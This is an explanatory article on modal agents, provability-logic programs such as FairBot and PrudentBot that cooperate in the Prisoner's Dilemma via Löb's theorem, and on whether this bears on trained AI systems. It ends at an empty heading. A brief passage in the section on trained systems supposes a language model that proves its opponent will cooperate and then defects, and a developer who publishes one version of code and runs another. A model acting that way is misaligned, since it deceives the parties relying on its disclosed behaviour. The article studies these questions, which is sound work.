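# Critiques of Modal Agents: Does Provability-Logic Cooperation Bear on Real AI Systems?

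## What was proved about modal agents?

Modal agents are idealised computer programs that read each other's source code and choose an action according to what they can prove about each other. A group of mathematicians and computer scientists devised them in April 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The group asked whether two programs that meet only once, with no contract and no reputation at stake, can cooperate without the risk that one cheats the other. They proved that a certain class of programs can, under strong assumptions. People have since argued about how much this matters for the AI systems that companies build, and much of that argument is about the theorems' assumptions.

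### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs of (2,2) for mutual cooperation, (1,1) for mutual defection, (3,0) if only the first player defects, and (0,3) if only the second does. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

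Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who know each other to be rational will reason alike and so should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this idea "superrationality". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the main paper on modal agents, makes the stronger assumption that the players are programs and that each receives the other's source code before it moves.

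The people who submit the programs now play a different game, in which they choose code instead of moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs, each able to read the other's source code, such that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 2 points each. A player who replaces one copy with any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. But this cooperation is very fragile. Critch points out that if a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the other will defect against it. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each published a CliqueBot in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee as a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues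 (2014) observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that these two programs would have defected against each other.

A list of acceptable opponents helps only if the designers foresee every program worth cooperating with. Simulating the opponent seems more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish running.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Proof offers a way around the endless simulation. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev described on the forum LessWrong in 2010, cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. In the idealised version the proof may have any length. The proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode source code, so statements about what programs do become statements of arithmetic. With □p for "p is provable in PA", FairBot's rule is:

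FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. This follows if PA is sound (everything it proves is true), because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates too.

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is much harder to predict. Each program needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate, and neither is programmed to cooperate first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them answered wrongly at first, as Critch had. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report similar results from talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the program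 would defect. Most of them pictured something like a stack overflow, in which proving that the first program cooperates requires proving that the second does, which requires proving that the first does, and so on without end.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if p is provable in PA, then p", then PA proves p. This is surprising because "if p is provable in PA, then p" seems harmless for any p, yet PA can prove it only for statements it already proves.

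Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots that different people may have written in different languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two source codes, PA proves □A→B and □B→A.
2. It follows that (□A∧□B)→(A∧B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A∧B)→(□A∧□B).
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □(A∧B)→(A∧B).
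5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A∧B.

Since PA proves that both programs cooperate, each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem supplies the missing first move with a single self-referring sentence, so no infinite regress is needed. Let M be A∧B, and let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then M". If Ψ has a proof, PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable. Combining this with what Ψ states yields a proof of M. Thus □Ψ→□M. Line 4 above is □M→M, so □Ψ→M. This is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has proved Ψ. PA can verify this proof too, which gives □Ψ, and M follows.

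Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection would seem just as consistent with their source code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2013 LessWrong post announcing the paper, LaVictoire attributes this asymmetry to what the programs search for. A proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. Proving that a FairBot defects would require proving that no proof of cooperation exists. PA cannot prove this because it cannot rule out a contradiction in its own axioms, from which everything would follow, including cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell make the same point with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies defect against each other when the limit on proof length is large, again by a version of Löb's theorem.

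No opponent can earn more than 2 points against FairBot, because earning 3 would require exploiting it, and FairBot cannot be exploited. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. Unlike the equilibrium between two CliqueBots, this one holds even if the programs differ in comments, style or programming language.

### Modal agents and the chain of worlds

FairBot's rule contains nothing except a statement about provability, and Barasz and colleagues built a whole class of programs on that pattern. They used Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which is ordinary propositional logic with the added symbol □, read as "provable", and with Löb's theorem as an axiom. A modal agent X is a program whose action against any opponent Z obeys a GL formula φ:

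X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C)

The Ys are simpler modal agents, and the formula φ may take into account their matches against Z. Every variable in φ must appear inside a □, so that X responds only to what is provable about Z. FairBot's formula is just □p, which involves no third parties. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, also count as modal agents.

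When two modal agents meet, each one's action is defined by a formula that mentions the other's action. GL's fixed-point theorem guarantees that these circular definitions have a solution, and a companion theorem guarantees that the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. Both theorems require the variables to appear inside a □. Every match between modal agents therefore has a definite outcome, which depends only on the two formulas and not on other details of the source code. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it reacts differently to two programs that behave identically.

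The outcome is also easy to compute, with no search through proofs. The method uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □p holds at a world if p holds at every lower one. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement that begins with □ holds there, including □⊥ ("PA proves a contradiction"). If p fails at any world, □p is false at every world above it, so □p can change its truth value only once. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that a modal agent's action must therefore stop changing above some world. That final action is the one the agent takes, assuming that PA and its extensions by consistency axioms contain no contradiction.

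When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate at world 0, because the provability statement they depend on holds there automatically. They cooperate at each higher world because they cooperate at all the worlds below it. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula becomes □⊥. FairBot cooperates at world 0, where even a contradiction is provable, but defects at every higher world because DefectBot defects at the worlds below. Arbital's *Modal combat* reaches the same two results algebraically. The fixed point is ⊤ (true) when FairBot plays itself and □⊥ when it plays DefectBot, and □⊥ is false as a statement of arithmetic.

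### PrudentBot

FairBot's one evident weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 2 points when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues anticipated the reply that this is decent behaviour, and answered with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold decides whether to go out and infect friends, while the virus "chooses" not to mutate into something worse. The virus is formally a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to repay it. LaVictoire adds that an agent should not make concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

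The group's improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates if and only if two proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's second test, which screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone, needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving in PA that no such proof exists would prove PA consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot do that unless it is inconsistent. In the chain of worlds, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, which blocks the proof in PA, but a proof in PA+1 can ignore that world. If both tests used only PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

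| Opponent | PrudentBot's action | Opponent's action | PrudentBot's points | FairBot's points against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D | C | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that PA proves to cooperate with FairBot can defect against CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent treats some third party, such as DefectBot. Once PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. From then on, if the agent considers only how its opponent treats the agent itself, its formula receives the same input from FairBot as from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

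PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against at least one program, so *Modal combat* overstates the result when it says that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot. The program, from the discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?*, cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation, which is FairBot's rule with a second □ in front. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 is one step too weak to prove that it defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot earns 1 point where FairBot earns 2. A PrudentBot that ran its second test in a stronger system would avoid this loss. Barasz and colleagues recommend stronger systems because they let an agent cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

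### Why no modal agent is best against all others

No modal agent does at least as well as every other against every opponent. One obstacle is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 2 points against TrollBot. An agent must defect against DefectBot to get 1 point there instead of 0, but it then fails TrollBot's condition and gets at most 1 point against TrollBot. No agent can therefore get the highest possible score against both opponents. The problem is general, because for any two modal agents that ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

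TrollBot may seem contrived, since it punishes a sensible choice made in some other match, and Barasz and colleagues remark that nobody should expect to meet one in nature. WaitFairBot is more troubling. Version K of WaitFairBot defects at every world up to K, whatever the opponent does. Above K, it cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated with it at every world from K upwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some height n. If K is larger than n, WaitFairBot matches DefectBot at all the worlds the agent has examined by the time it reaches world K, so the agent defects there and WaitFairBot never cooperates, though it would have cooperated with CooperateBot. Because a finite formula checks only finitely many levels, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails in this way against some version of WaitFairBot.

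Modal agents also cannot distinguish between two agents that always act alike. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, so a program that cooperated only with FairBot's exact code could easily exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot act the same way against every opponent. LaVictoire concluded that modal agents are probably too restrictive a class for formalising more advanced decision theories, though Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker but still useful standard of optimality exists.

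### What the 2014 authors claimed

Barasz and colleagues claimed to have formalised a robust kind of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and to have given some support to the intuition behind superrationality. They also stated that versions with limited proof length would behave the same way if the limits were large enough. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate. They called the set-up artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and also because even the versions with limited proofs might need intractably long computations. In the workshop version, LaVictoire and colleagues added that access to an opponent's source code would be unusual even among artificial agents. They treated such access as the limiting case of the partial information that agents normally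 have about each other, and suggested that the results may extend to agents with probabilistic beliefs insofar as those agents still rely on deduction.

The group also claimed little about other games or other kinds of agent. In games with several acceptable outcomes, the analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no guidance for solving it. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* shows that the contest between modal agents has no equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues saw only the slightest analogy between their agents and human beings who try to read each other's minds. They thought governments and corporations were a closer match, but did not expect the theorems to apply straightforwardly to those either. They wrote that their work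 did not show that a better approach to decision theory is practical and was "only a demonstration that it is possible".

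## Do the results need a sound proof system and unlimited computation?

The theorems about modal agents assume that PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, and that agents can search proofs of any length. Soundness prevents opponents from exploiting FairBot. Unlimited search guarantees that FairBot finds a proof of its opponent's cooperation whenever one exists.

### What goes wrong in an unsound system

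FairBot is safe only if an opponent that provably cooperates actually cooperates. A consistent proof system does not guarantee this. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot refute this axiom, so the extended system is consistent, but it is not sound. Suppose a FairBot that uses this system meets an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The FairBot proves from its false axiom that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too. PA is in fact consistent, so the opponent defects and the FairBot gets 0 points. A FairBot that used PA would find no proof and would defect.

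Barasz and colleagues remark that, despite its false axiom, this FairBot still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, which contains the opposite axiom. Both systems include PA, which is enough for the Löbian argument. Agents can therefore cooperate without agreeing on all of arithmetic, but each is safe only if what it proves about its opponents is true.

The example depends on an opponent that may search forever for a contradiction. Against programs that always finish, consistency is enough. If such a program defects, PA can prove this by retracing the computation, so any extension of PA that also proved cooperation would be inconsistent. Critch and colleagues also assume soundness for their time-limited agents, but they need only consistency when the opponents always finish.

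For PA, either assumption is mild. PA's axioms state elementary facts about addition, multiplication and induction, and hardly any mathematician doubts them. But by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove its own soundness, so FairBot cannot check the assumption and the designer has to guarantee it.

A system that learns fallible beliefs from data has no equivalent of soundness. The nearest substitute is calibration, meaning that about 95% of the statements the system believes with 95% confidence are true. An agent that cooperated only when it was 95% confident that its opponent would cooperate would lose to a defector in about 5% of the cases where it cooperated. But this figure holds only for opponents like those the agent is calibrated on. An adversary who can read the agent's code can look for its errors and write a program that exploits them, just as the opponent above exploits a false axiom.

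Critch and colleagues argue that their results do not depend on the rigidity of logic. They describe an agent that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least 0.5 and a large enough limit on proof length, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. This result covers random actions, but the agents' beliefs about those actions are still theorems of a system assumed to be sound.

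### Modal UDT and proofs about actions not taken

FairBot's rule fits only one kind of game. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a more general proposal, in which an agent considers what would follow if its own program produced each possible output. Vladimir Slepnev translated a version of it into GL. This version, modal UDT, receives a description of a decision problem with a finite list of actions and a ranked list of outcomes, and proceeds as follows:

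1. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions in a fixed order, looking for a proof that taking the action implies that outcome. It takes the first action for which such a proof exists.
2. If it finds none, it repeats the search for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If no action provably implies any outcome, it takes a default action.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. A second box always contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor works by running the agent's program. PA then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Modal UDT first searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action, and because PA is sound, it would receive $1,001,000, which is impossible. So it finds no such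 proof, searches next for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

In logic, "if I take this action, I get this outcome" is true whenever the agent does not take the action, and this can lead the agent to choose the worse option. For example, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if PA proves the statement p, "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If PA proves p, the agent takes the $5, which makes the first half of p true. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the $10. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □p→p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, and the agent takes the $5. Researchers call such proofs spurious because they concern an action that the agent rejects only because of the proof.

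An early remedy was the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it will not take. If the proof system is sound, no such proof can exist. Modal UDT has much the same effect because it considers the best outcome first. A proof that it will not take some action would also prove, trivially, that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which soundness rules out, or an earlier action on its list that does lead to the best outcome.

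In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the main paper on modal agents, proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. The result covers "provably extensional" problems, where GL proves that two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. For each such problem there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+φ. In the original proof, φ lists the outcome of every action, so the agent is given the answer as an axiom.

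*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a weaker condition is enough. Modal UDT does at least as well as any given modal decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the other theory does and what outcome it gets. The discussion of that post credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a further simplification. A strong enough consistency axiom settles all the relevant formulas, so PA+n is enough for a large enough n, where each system in the series adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent.

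The necessary n varies from problem to problem, and no fixed system is strong enough for all of them. Fallenstein showed this in January 2015 with "evil" decision problems, which formalise an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. For any modal decision theory T, there is an evil problem that gives the second-best outcome to agents that act as T would in that problem, and the best outcome to all others. The problem is extensional, since the outcome depends only on the agent's action, yet T does worse than a program that always takes some other action. One commenter replied that the problem only requires a calculation slightly too hard for T, and that T could do as well as the other program if it were told what that program does.

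The optimality result does not extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma between modal agents, because an opponent like FairBot responds to what is provable about the agent. LaVictoire and Herreshoff constructed two simple problems of this kind. In one, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes action a; in the other, if and only if PA proves that it does not take a. For each problem, some constant program succeeds, but no modal decision theory succeeds at both. At world 0 every statement that begins with □ is true, so the theory takes the same action there in both problems. Anything PA proves must hold at every world, including world 0, so PA cannot prove that the theory takes a in one problem and avoids it in the other.

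Spurious reasoning also returns when outcomes depend on provability. In an example by Fallenstein, action 2 always yields the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, when it yields the worst. Any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA is sound and so cannot have proved that the agent does not take it. But modal UDT takes action 2. Since it can prove that action 2 yields the middle outcome, it would take action 1 only after proving that action 1 yields the best or middle one. From this, PA proves, using Löb's theorem, that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it does not. It follows that action 1 implies the worst outcome, which is true only because the agent never takes action 1.

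Even a strong proof system cannot always predict a modal agent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of modal UDT that uses a stronger proof system for each successive search. If the environment uses a strong proof system to predict this agent, a program that always takes the same action can outperform it.

### Limits on the length of proofs

Barasz and colleagues called their move from programs to formulas a "bait-and-switch". They based their claim that the theorems also hold for programs with limited proof length on already known bounded versions of Löb's theorem.

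Critch (2016), published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, worked out the central case. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself", where FairBot_k is a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. Suppose the proof system can show, for all sufficiently large k, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Suppose also that f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold k̂. This form of the theorem, which Critch and colleagues use, assumes that the work of checking a proof within the system is proportional to the proof's length. For FairBot_k, f(k) is k, and the first condition holds by the definition of the program.

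The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping count of the characters:

1. Let Ψ[k] be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". Choose g so that it grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f.
2. If Ψ[k] has a proof that short, the system can check it and combine the result with what Ψ[k] states. For large k this gives a proof of p[k] that fits within f(k) characters.
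3. By assumption, p[k] is then true. This establishes Ψ[k] for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
4. Applying that proof to one particular k requires little more than writing k down, which takes about log k characters. For large k the result fits within g(k) characters.
5. So Ψ[k] does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p[k] follows.

The theorem has a threshold because steps 2 and 4 need room for the extra characters. When k is 10, FairBot_k defects even against CooperateBot, because no useful proof is that short. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is ample to prove that DefectBot defects. They do not have a general method for calculating how long the proofs must be for each match, and they list this as an open problem.

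Critch also extended the result to agents that are not copies of each other. An agent is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists that its opponent cooperates. The permitted proof length increases with the length of the opponent's source code, at a rate set by the function G. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once their parameters are large enough. FairBot_k can therefore cooperate with many programs not designed to match it.

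The same theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues use it to show that two copies of CUPOD(k) ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defect against each other for large k. CUPOD(k) is the seemingly generous counterpart of FairBot_k, and it never exploits anyone. The proof substitutes "CUPOD(k) defects against itself" for p[k]. Under the bounded theorem, a prediction of either cooperation or defection is self-fulfilling, so the outcome depends on which action the programmer has tied to finding a proof.

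Matches without such a self-fulfilling statement are much harder to settle. Critch and colleagues conjecture that for large k FairBot_k defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they could not prove it. A proof would have to show that one agent's search fails and that the other agent cannot prove this failure. For similar reasons they left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, though they thought existing methods might be enough to build one. In 2022 they wrote that it was still unclear whether known results in logic could be used to build bounded versions of all modal agents. This is much weaker than the 2014 paper's claim, which the bounded theorem supports only for FairBot and its close variants.

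### The cost of finding a proof

Even when a short proof exists, finding it can take too long. Critch and colleagues' version of FairBot_k goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof, so the running time grows exponentially with k. Their code draws on 100 printable characters, which gives 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2019 that this search could take too much computation, and proposed agents that simulate each other instead.

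Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which help people write and check formal proofs, already use heuristics to guide their searches. An opponent could even include a suitable proof as a comment in its source code, since checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. But the proof must fit the details of both programs. The more a designer relies on a prepared proof, the less the programs can vary, and in the extreme case their cooperation becomes as fragile as CliqueBot's.

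Guided search can prevent FairBot from cooperating, but it does not make FairBot less safe, because FairBot defects when it misses a proof. The bounded theorem requires a proof that the agent will cooperate whenever a short enough proof exists. A program that tries the most likely candidates first and then all the others meets this condition. If it stops after the most likely ones, someone has to prove that the right candidate is among them.

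AI theorem provers make it more plausible that an agent could find a difficult proof in a reasonable time. However, Löbian cooperation also requires each agent to prove that the other's search will succeed. If a neural network guides that search, the agent must prove something about the network's behaviour.

Two of the 2014 authors wrote software that can run tournaments between dozens of modal agents, but it computes the results from the agents' formulas without searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore posed the challenge of implementing FairBot_k in HOL or Coq and having two copies halt with mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer. They conjectured that this is possible and asked how much the two programs could differ before cooperation failed.

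### Payor's lemma

A simpler proof of cooperation would reduce some of these costs. Critch offered one in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor. The lemma states that if a system proves □(□x→x)→x, then it proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out the proof in six lines:

1. x→(□x→x) is a tautology.
2. Therefore □x→□(□x→x), since anything that provably follows from a provable statement is provable.
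3. □(□x→x)→x, by assumption.
4. □x→x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x→x), because line 4 has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if verifying that everyone cooperates is enough to make everyone cooperate (□x→x). If each member cooperates on verifying that the group is trustworthy, the lemma implies that they all cooperate. The argument works for more than two agents and does not need the self-referring sentence Ψ. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

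These agents still depend on the assumptions behind FairBot. They too act on what they can prove about others, so their safety requires soundness. Consistency matters when one of them meets DefectBot. The statement "everyone cooperates" is then false, so the agent cooperates only if PA proves □⊥→⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, so the agent defects. But as with FairBot, PA cannot prove that the agent defects, so a PrudentBot would again need PA+1 for its second test.

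Payor's Lemma is most promising for reasoning under uncertainty. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails when □ stands for a high degree of belief instead of proof. *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, a 2025 post, explains that this is to be expected, because Löb's theorem makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x, whereas a person can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate and still think x unlikely. The post also calls Löbian cooperation fragile, because the choice between PA and PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even though it should hardly matter to someone who is almost certain that both systems are sound.

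Payor's lemma is less sensitive to uncertainty because its proof combines beliefs in fewer places. If x and "x implies y" each have a probability of 90%, y is guaranteed a probability of only 80%, and this guarantee soon weakens as such steps are chained. In line 2 of the proof, however, the implication is a tautology, so y is at least as probable as x. The lemma can therefore hold for agents that act on high probabilities, provided they are certain of whatever is provable. Someone must still prove how each agent acts on its beliefs, and *Comparing Payor and Loeb* leaves open how to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure.

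## Could trained AI systems cooperate in this way?

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs using a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. The theorems about modal agents assume that each agent has a true copy of its opponent's code, can prove from it what the opponent will do, and bases its own action on such a proof. Trained networks normally meet none of these conditions.

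### True copies, proofs and actions

Developers can publish a network's weights, but a language model's output also depends on its instructions, the tools and documents it can use, and usually random numbers. A developer who wanted to cheat could also publish one version and run another. FairBot is protected only if the code it reads is the code its opponent runs.

Some developers may still have good reasons to disclose their code. In Filan's (2026) interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that manages its donations. Others can then read or run that code, as in a program game. If the charity keeps its code secret, the theory does not apply.

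Critch and colleagues defend the assumption of transparency by comparing it with what a Nash equilibrium requires. To reach an equilibrium in a single round, players need a correct idea of each other's plans, which they usually get by communicating. Players who understand each other that well could often reveal their source code or commitments instead, and reach a better outcome. This is fair for games in which the best choice depends on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players can reach the equilibrium while knowing nothing about each other.

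Even an accurate copy of a network's weights rarely allows a useful proof. For any fixed input, a network performs a finite calculation, and PA can in principle prove the result by retracing every step. But a typical network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it produces, so such a proof would run to billions of characters. The proof that two FairBots cooperate is far shorter because a single line of code contains the reason they cooperate, whereas nobody writes such a line into a trained network.

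One network cannot easily learn to read another's weights either. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the reader's input must be large enough to hold all the other network's weights. If two networks must read each other, each has to keep growing to fit the other. Weights are also a poor description of behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing what it does, and training from different random starting points can produce networks that behave similarly but have very different weights.

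Bounded FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof, so it defects against a network it cannot analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because FairBot rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, as well as programs that themselves reward such cooperation. Opponents made of "spaghetti code" gain nothing by cooperating with it. Critch and colleagues leave open under what conditions a whole population would evolve in this direction. For neural networks, the incentive can help only if developers have a way to make a network's cooperation provable.

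A network would also have to act on its proofs. Löb's theorem applies to FairBot because FairBot's code makes it cooperate once it finds the right proof. A language model could write a correct proof that its opponent will cooperate and then defect. Critch and colleagues list what an agent that does not reason in formal logic would need for their results to apply:

- a language for its beliefs that can express numbers and computable functions;
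- a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs;
- a way to represent these derivations and refer to their cost.

They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, because adding them makes any reasoner better at deduction. But an opponent would need to prove that a system's beliefs control its actions, and the abilities do not guarantee this.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a network write a short program that plays for it. The program can contain FairBot's rule, and the opponent needs to analyse only the program.

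### Trusting and suspicious partners

Some people accept the mathematics but deny that it applies to real partners. Suppose you can choose between two opponents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice follows FairBot's rule and defects unless she knows that you will cooperate. Bob follows CUPOD's rule and cooperates unless he knows that you will defect. Bob seems the better partner, and two people like Bob seem more likely to cooperate than two people like Alice, even though copies of CUPOD defect against each other when they can search long enough proofs.

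Mathematically, Bob is the better opponent for both players, as common sense suggests. With unlimited proofs, the chain of worlds gives the result of a match between Alice and Bob. At world 0 every provability statement holds, so Alice's program cooperates and Bob's defects. At every higher world, Alice's program defects because Bob's defected at world 0, and Bob's cooperates because Alice's cooperated there. Alice therefore gets 3 points against Bob and 2 against another Alice, while Bob gets 1 point against another Bob and 0 against Alice. The result conflicts with common sense only in how two players of the same kind treat each other.

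Defenders of the theorems have replied that Bob's program is not really more cooperative, because it would defect against FairBot, but the calculation above shows the reverse. They have also argued that Löbian cooperation reflects a deep principle that Bob's rule lacks. But a program that searches for both kinds of proof and acts on the first search that succeeds will cooperate with its own copy if it searches for a proof of cooperation first, and otherwise defect. It is hard to believe that anything like search order decides how two people treat each other when both intend to do whatever the other does.

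The limit on proof length explains the disagreement better. Players who can prove very little always take their default action, and Bob's default is to cooperate.

| Players | If they can prove very little | If they can prove enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two Alices | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Two Bobs | Both cooperate | Both defect |

People can prove almost nothing about each other, so common sense about Alice and Bob matches the middle column. The theorems are about the right-hand column. For now, neural networks that have only each other's weights are much closer to people than to FairBot in what they can prove about each other.

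### A cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues tried to apply the idea to human institutions, such as companies that can inspect each other's policies. They drafted a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have prepared themselves to cooperate. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, attach their records, and sign a statement that argues as follows:

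1. The document and the records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read them, and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies and culture make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore, both institutions will cooperate.

The affidavit is not a contract and provides no way to enforce it. Critch and colleagues admit that the argument is circular, but reply that the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes some circular arguments valid. They also warn that institutions with a policy like Bob's could defect once they become transparent, and advise them to adopt a policy like Alice's before then.

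The argument is weakest at step 2. A reader who doubts the prediction has no reason to accept it just because it appears in a signed document. FairBot avoids this difficulty because it searches for a valid proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists. The affidavit's argument is simpler and more openly circular. Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether it could be turned into a proof of Löb's theorem.

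Step 3 is also much harder to establish for an institution than for a program. Two companies that planned to cheat could sign the same affidavit, so its value depends on whether the inspectors can tell what each company will do. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work is adopting the right policies and carrying out the inspections.

They cite research on currency crises as evidence that prophecies can fulfil themselves, though they also quote the economist Paul Krugman's warning that self-fulfilling crises are hard to tell apart from unavoidable ones. The comparison is also imperfect, because selling a currency is in each person's interest when everyone else is selling, whereas an institution in the Prisoner's Dilemma that expects the other to cooperate still gains by defecting and must keep to its policy anyway. The affidavit might help institutions coordinate if they are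 already bound to their policies, but it does not show how to bind them.

### Cooperation by simulation

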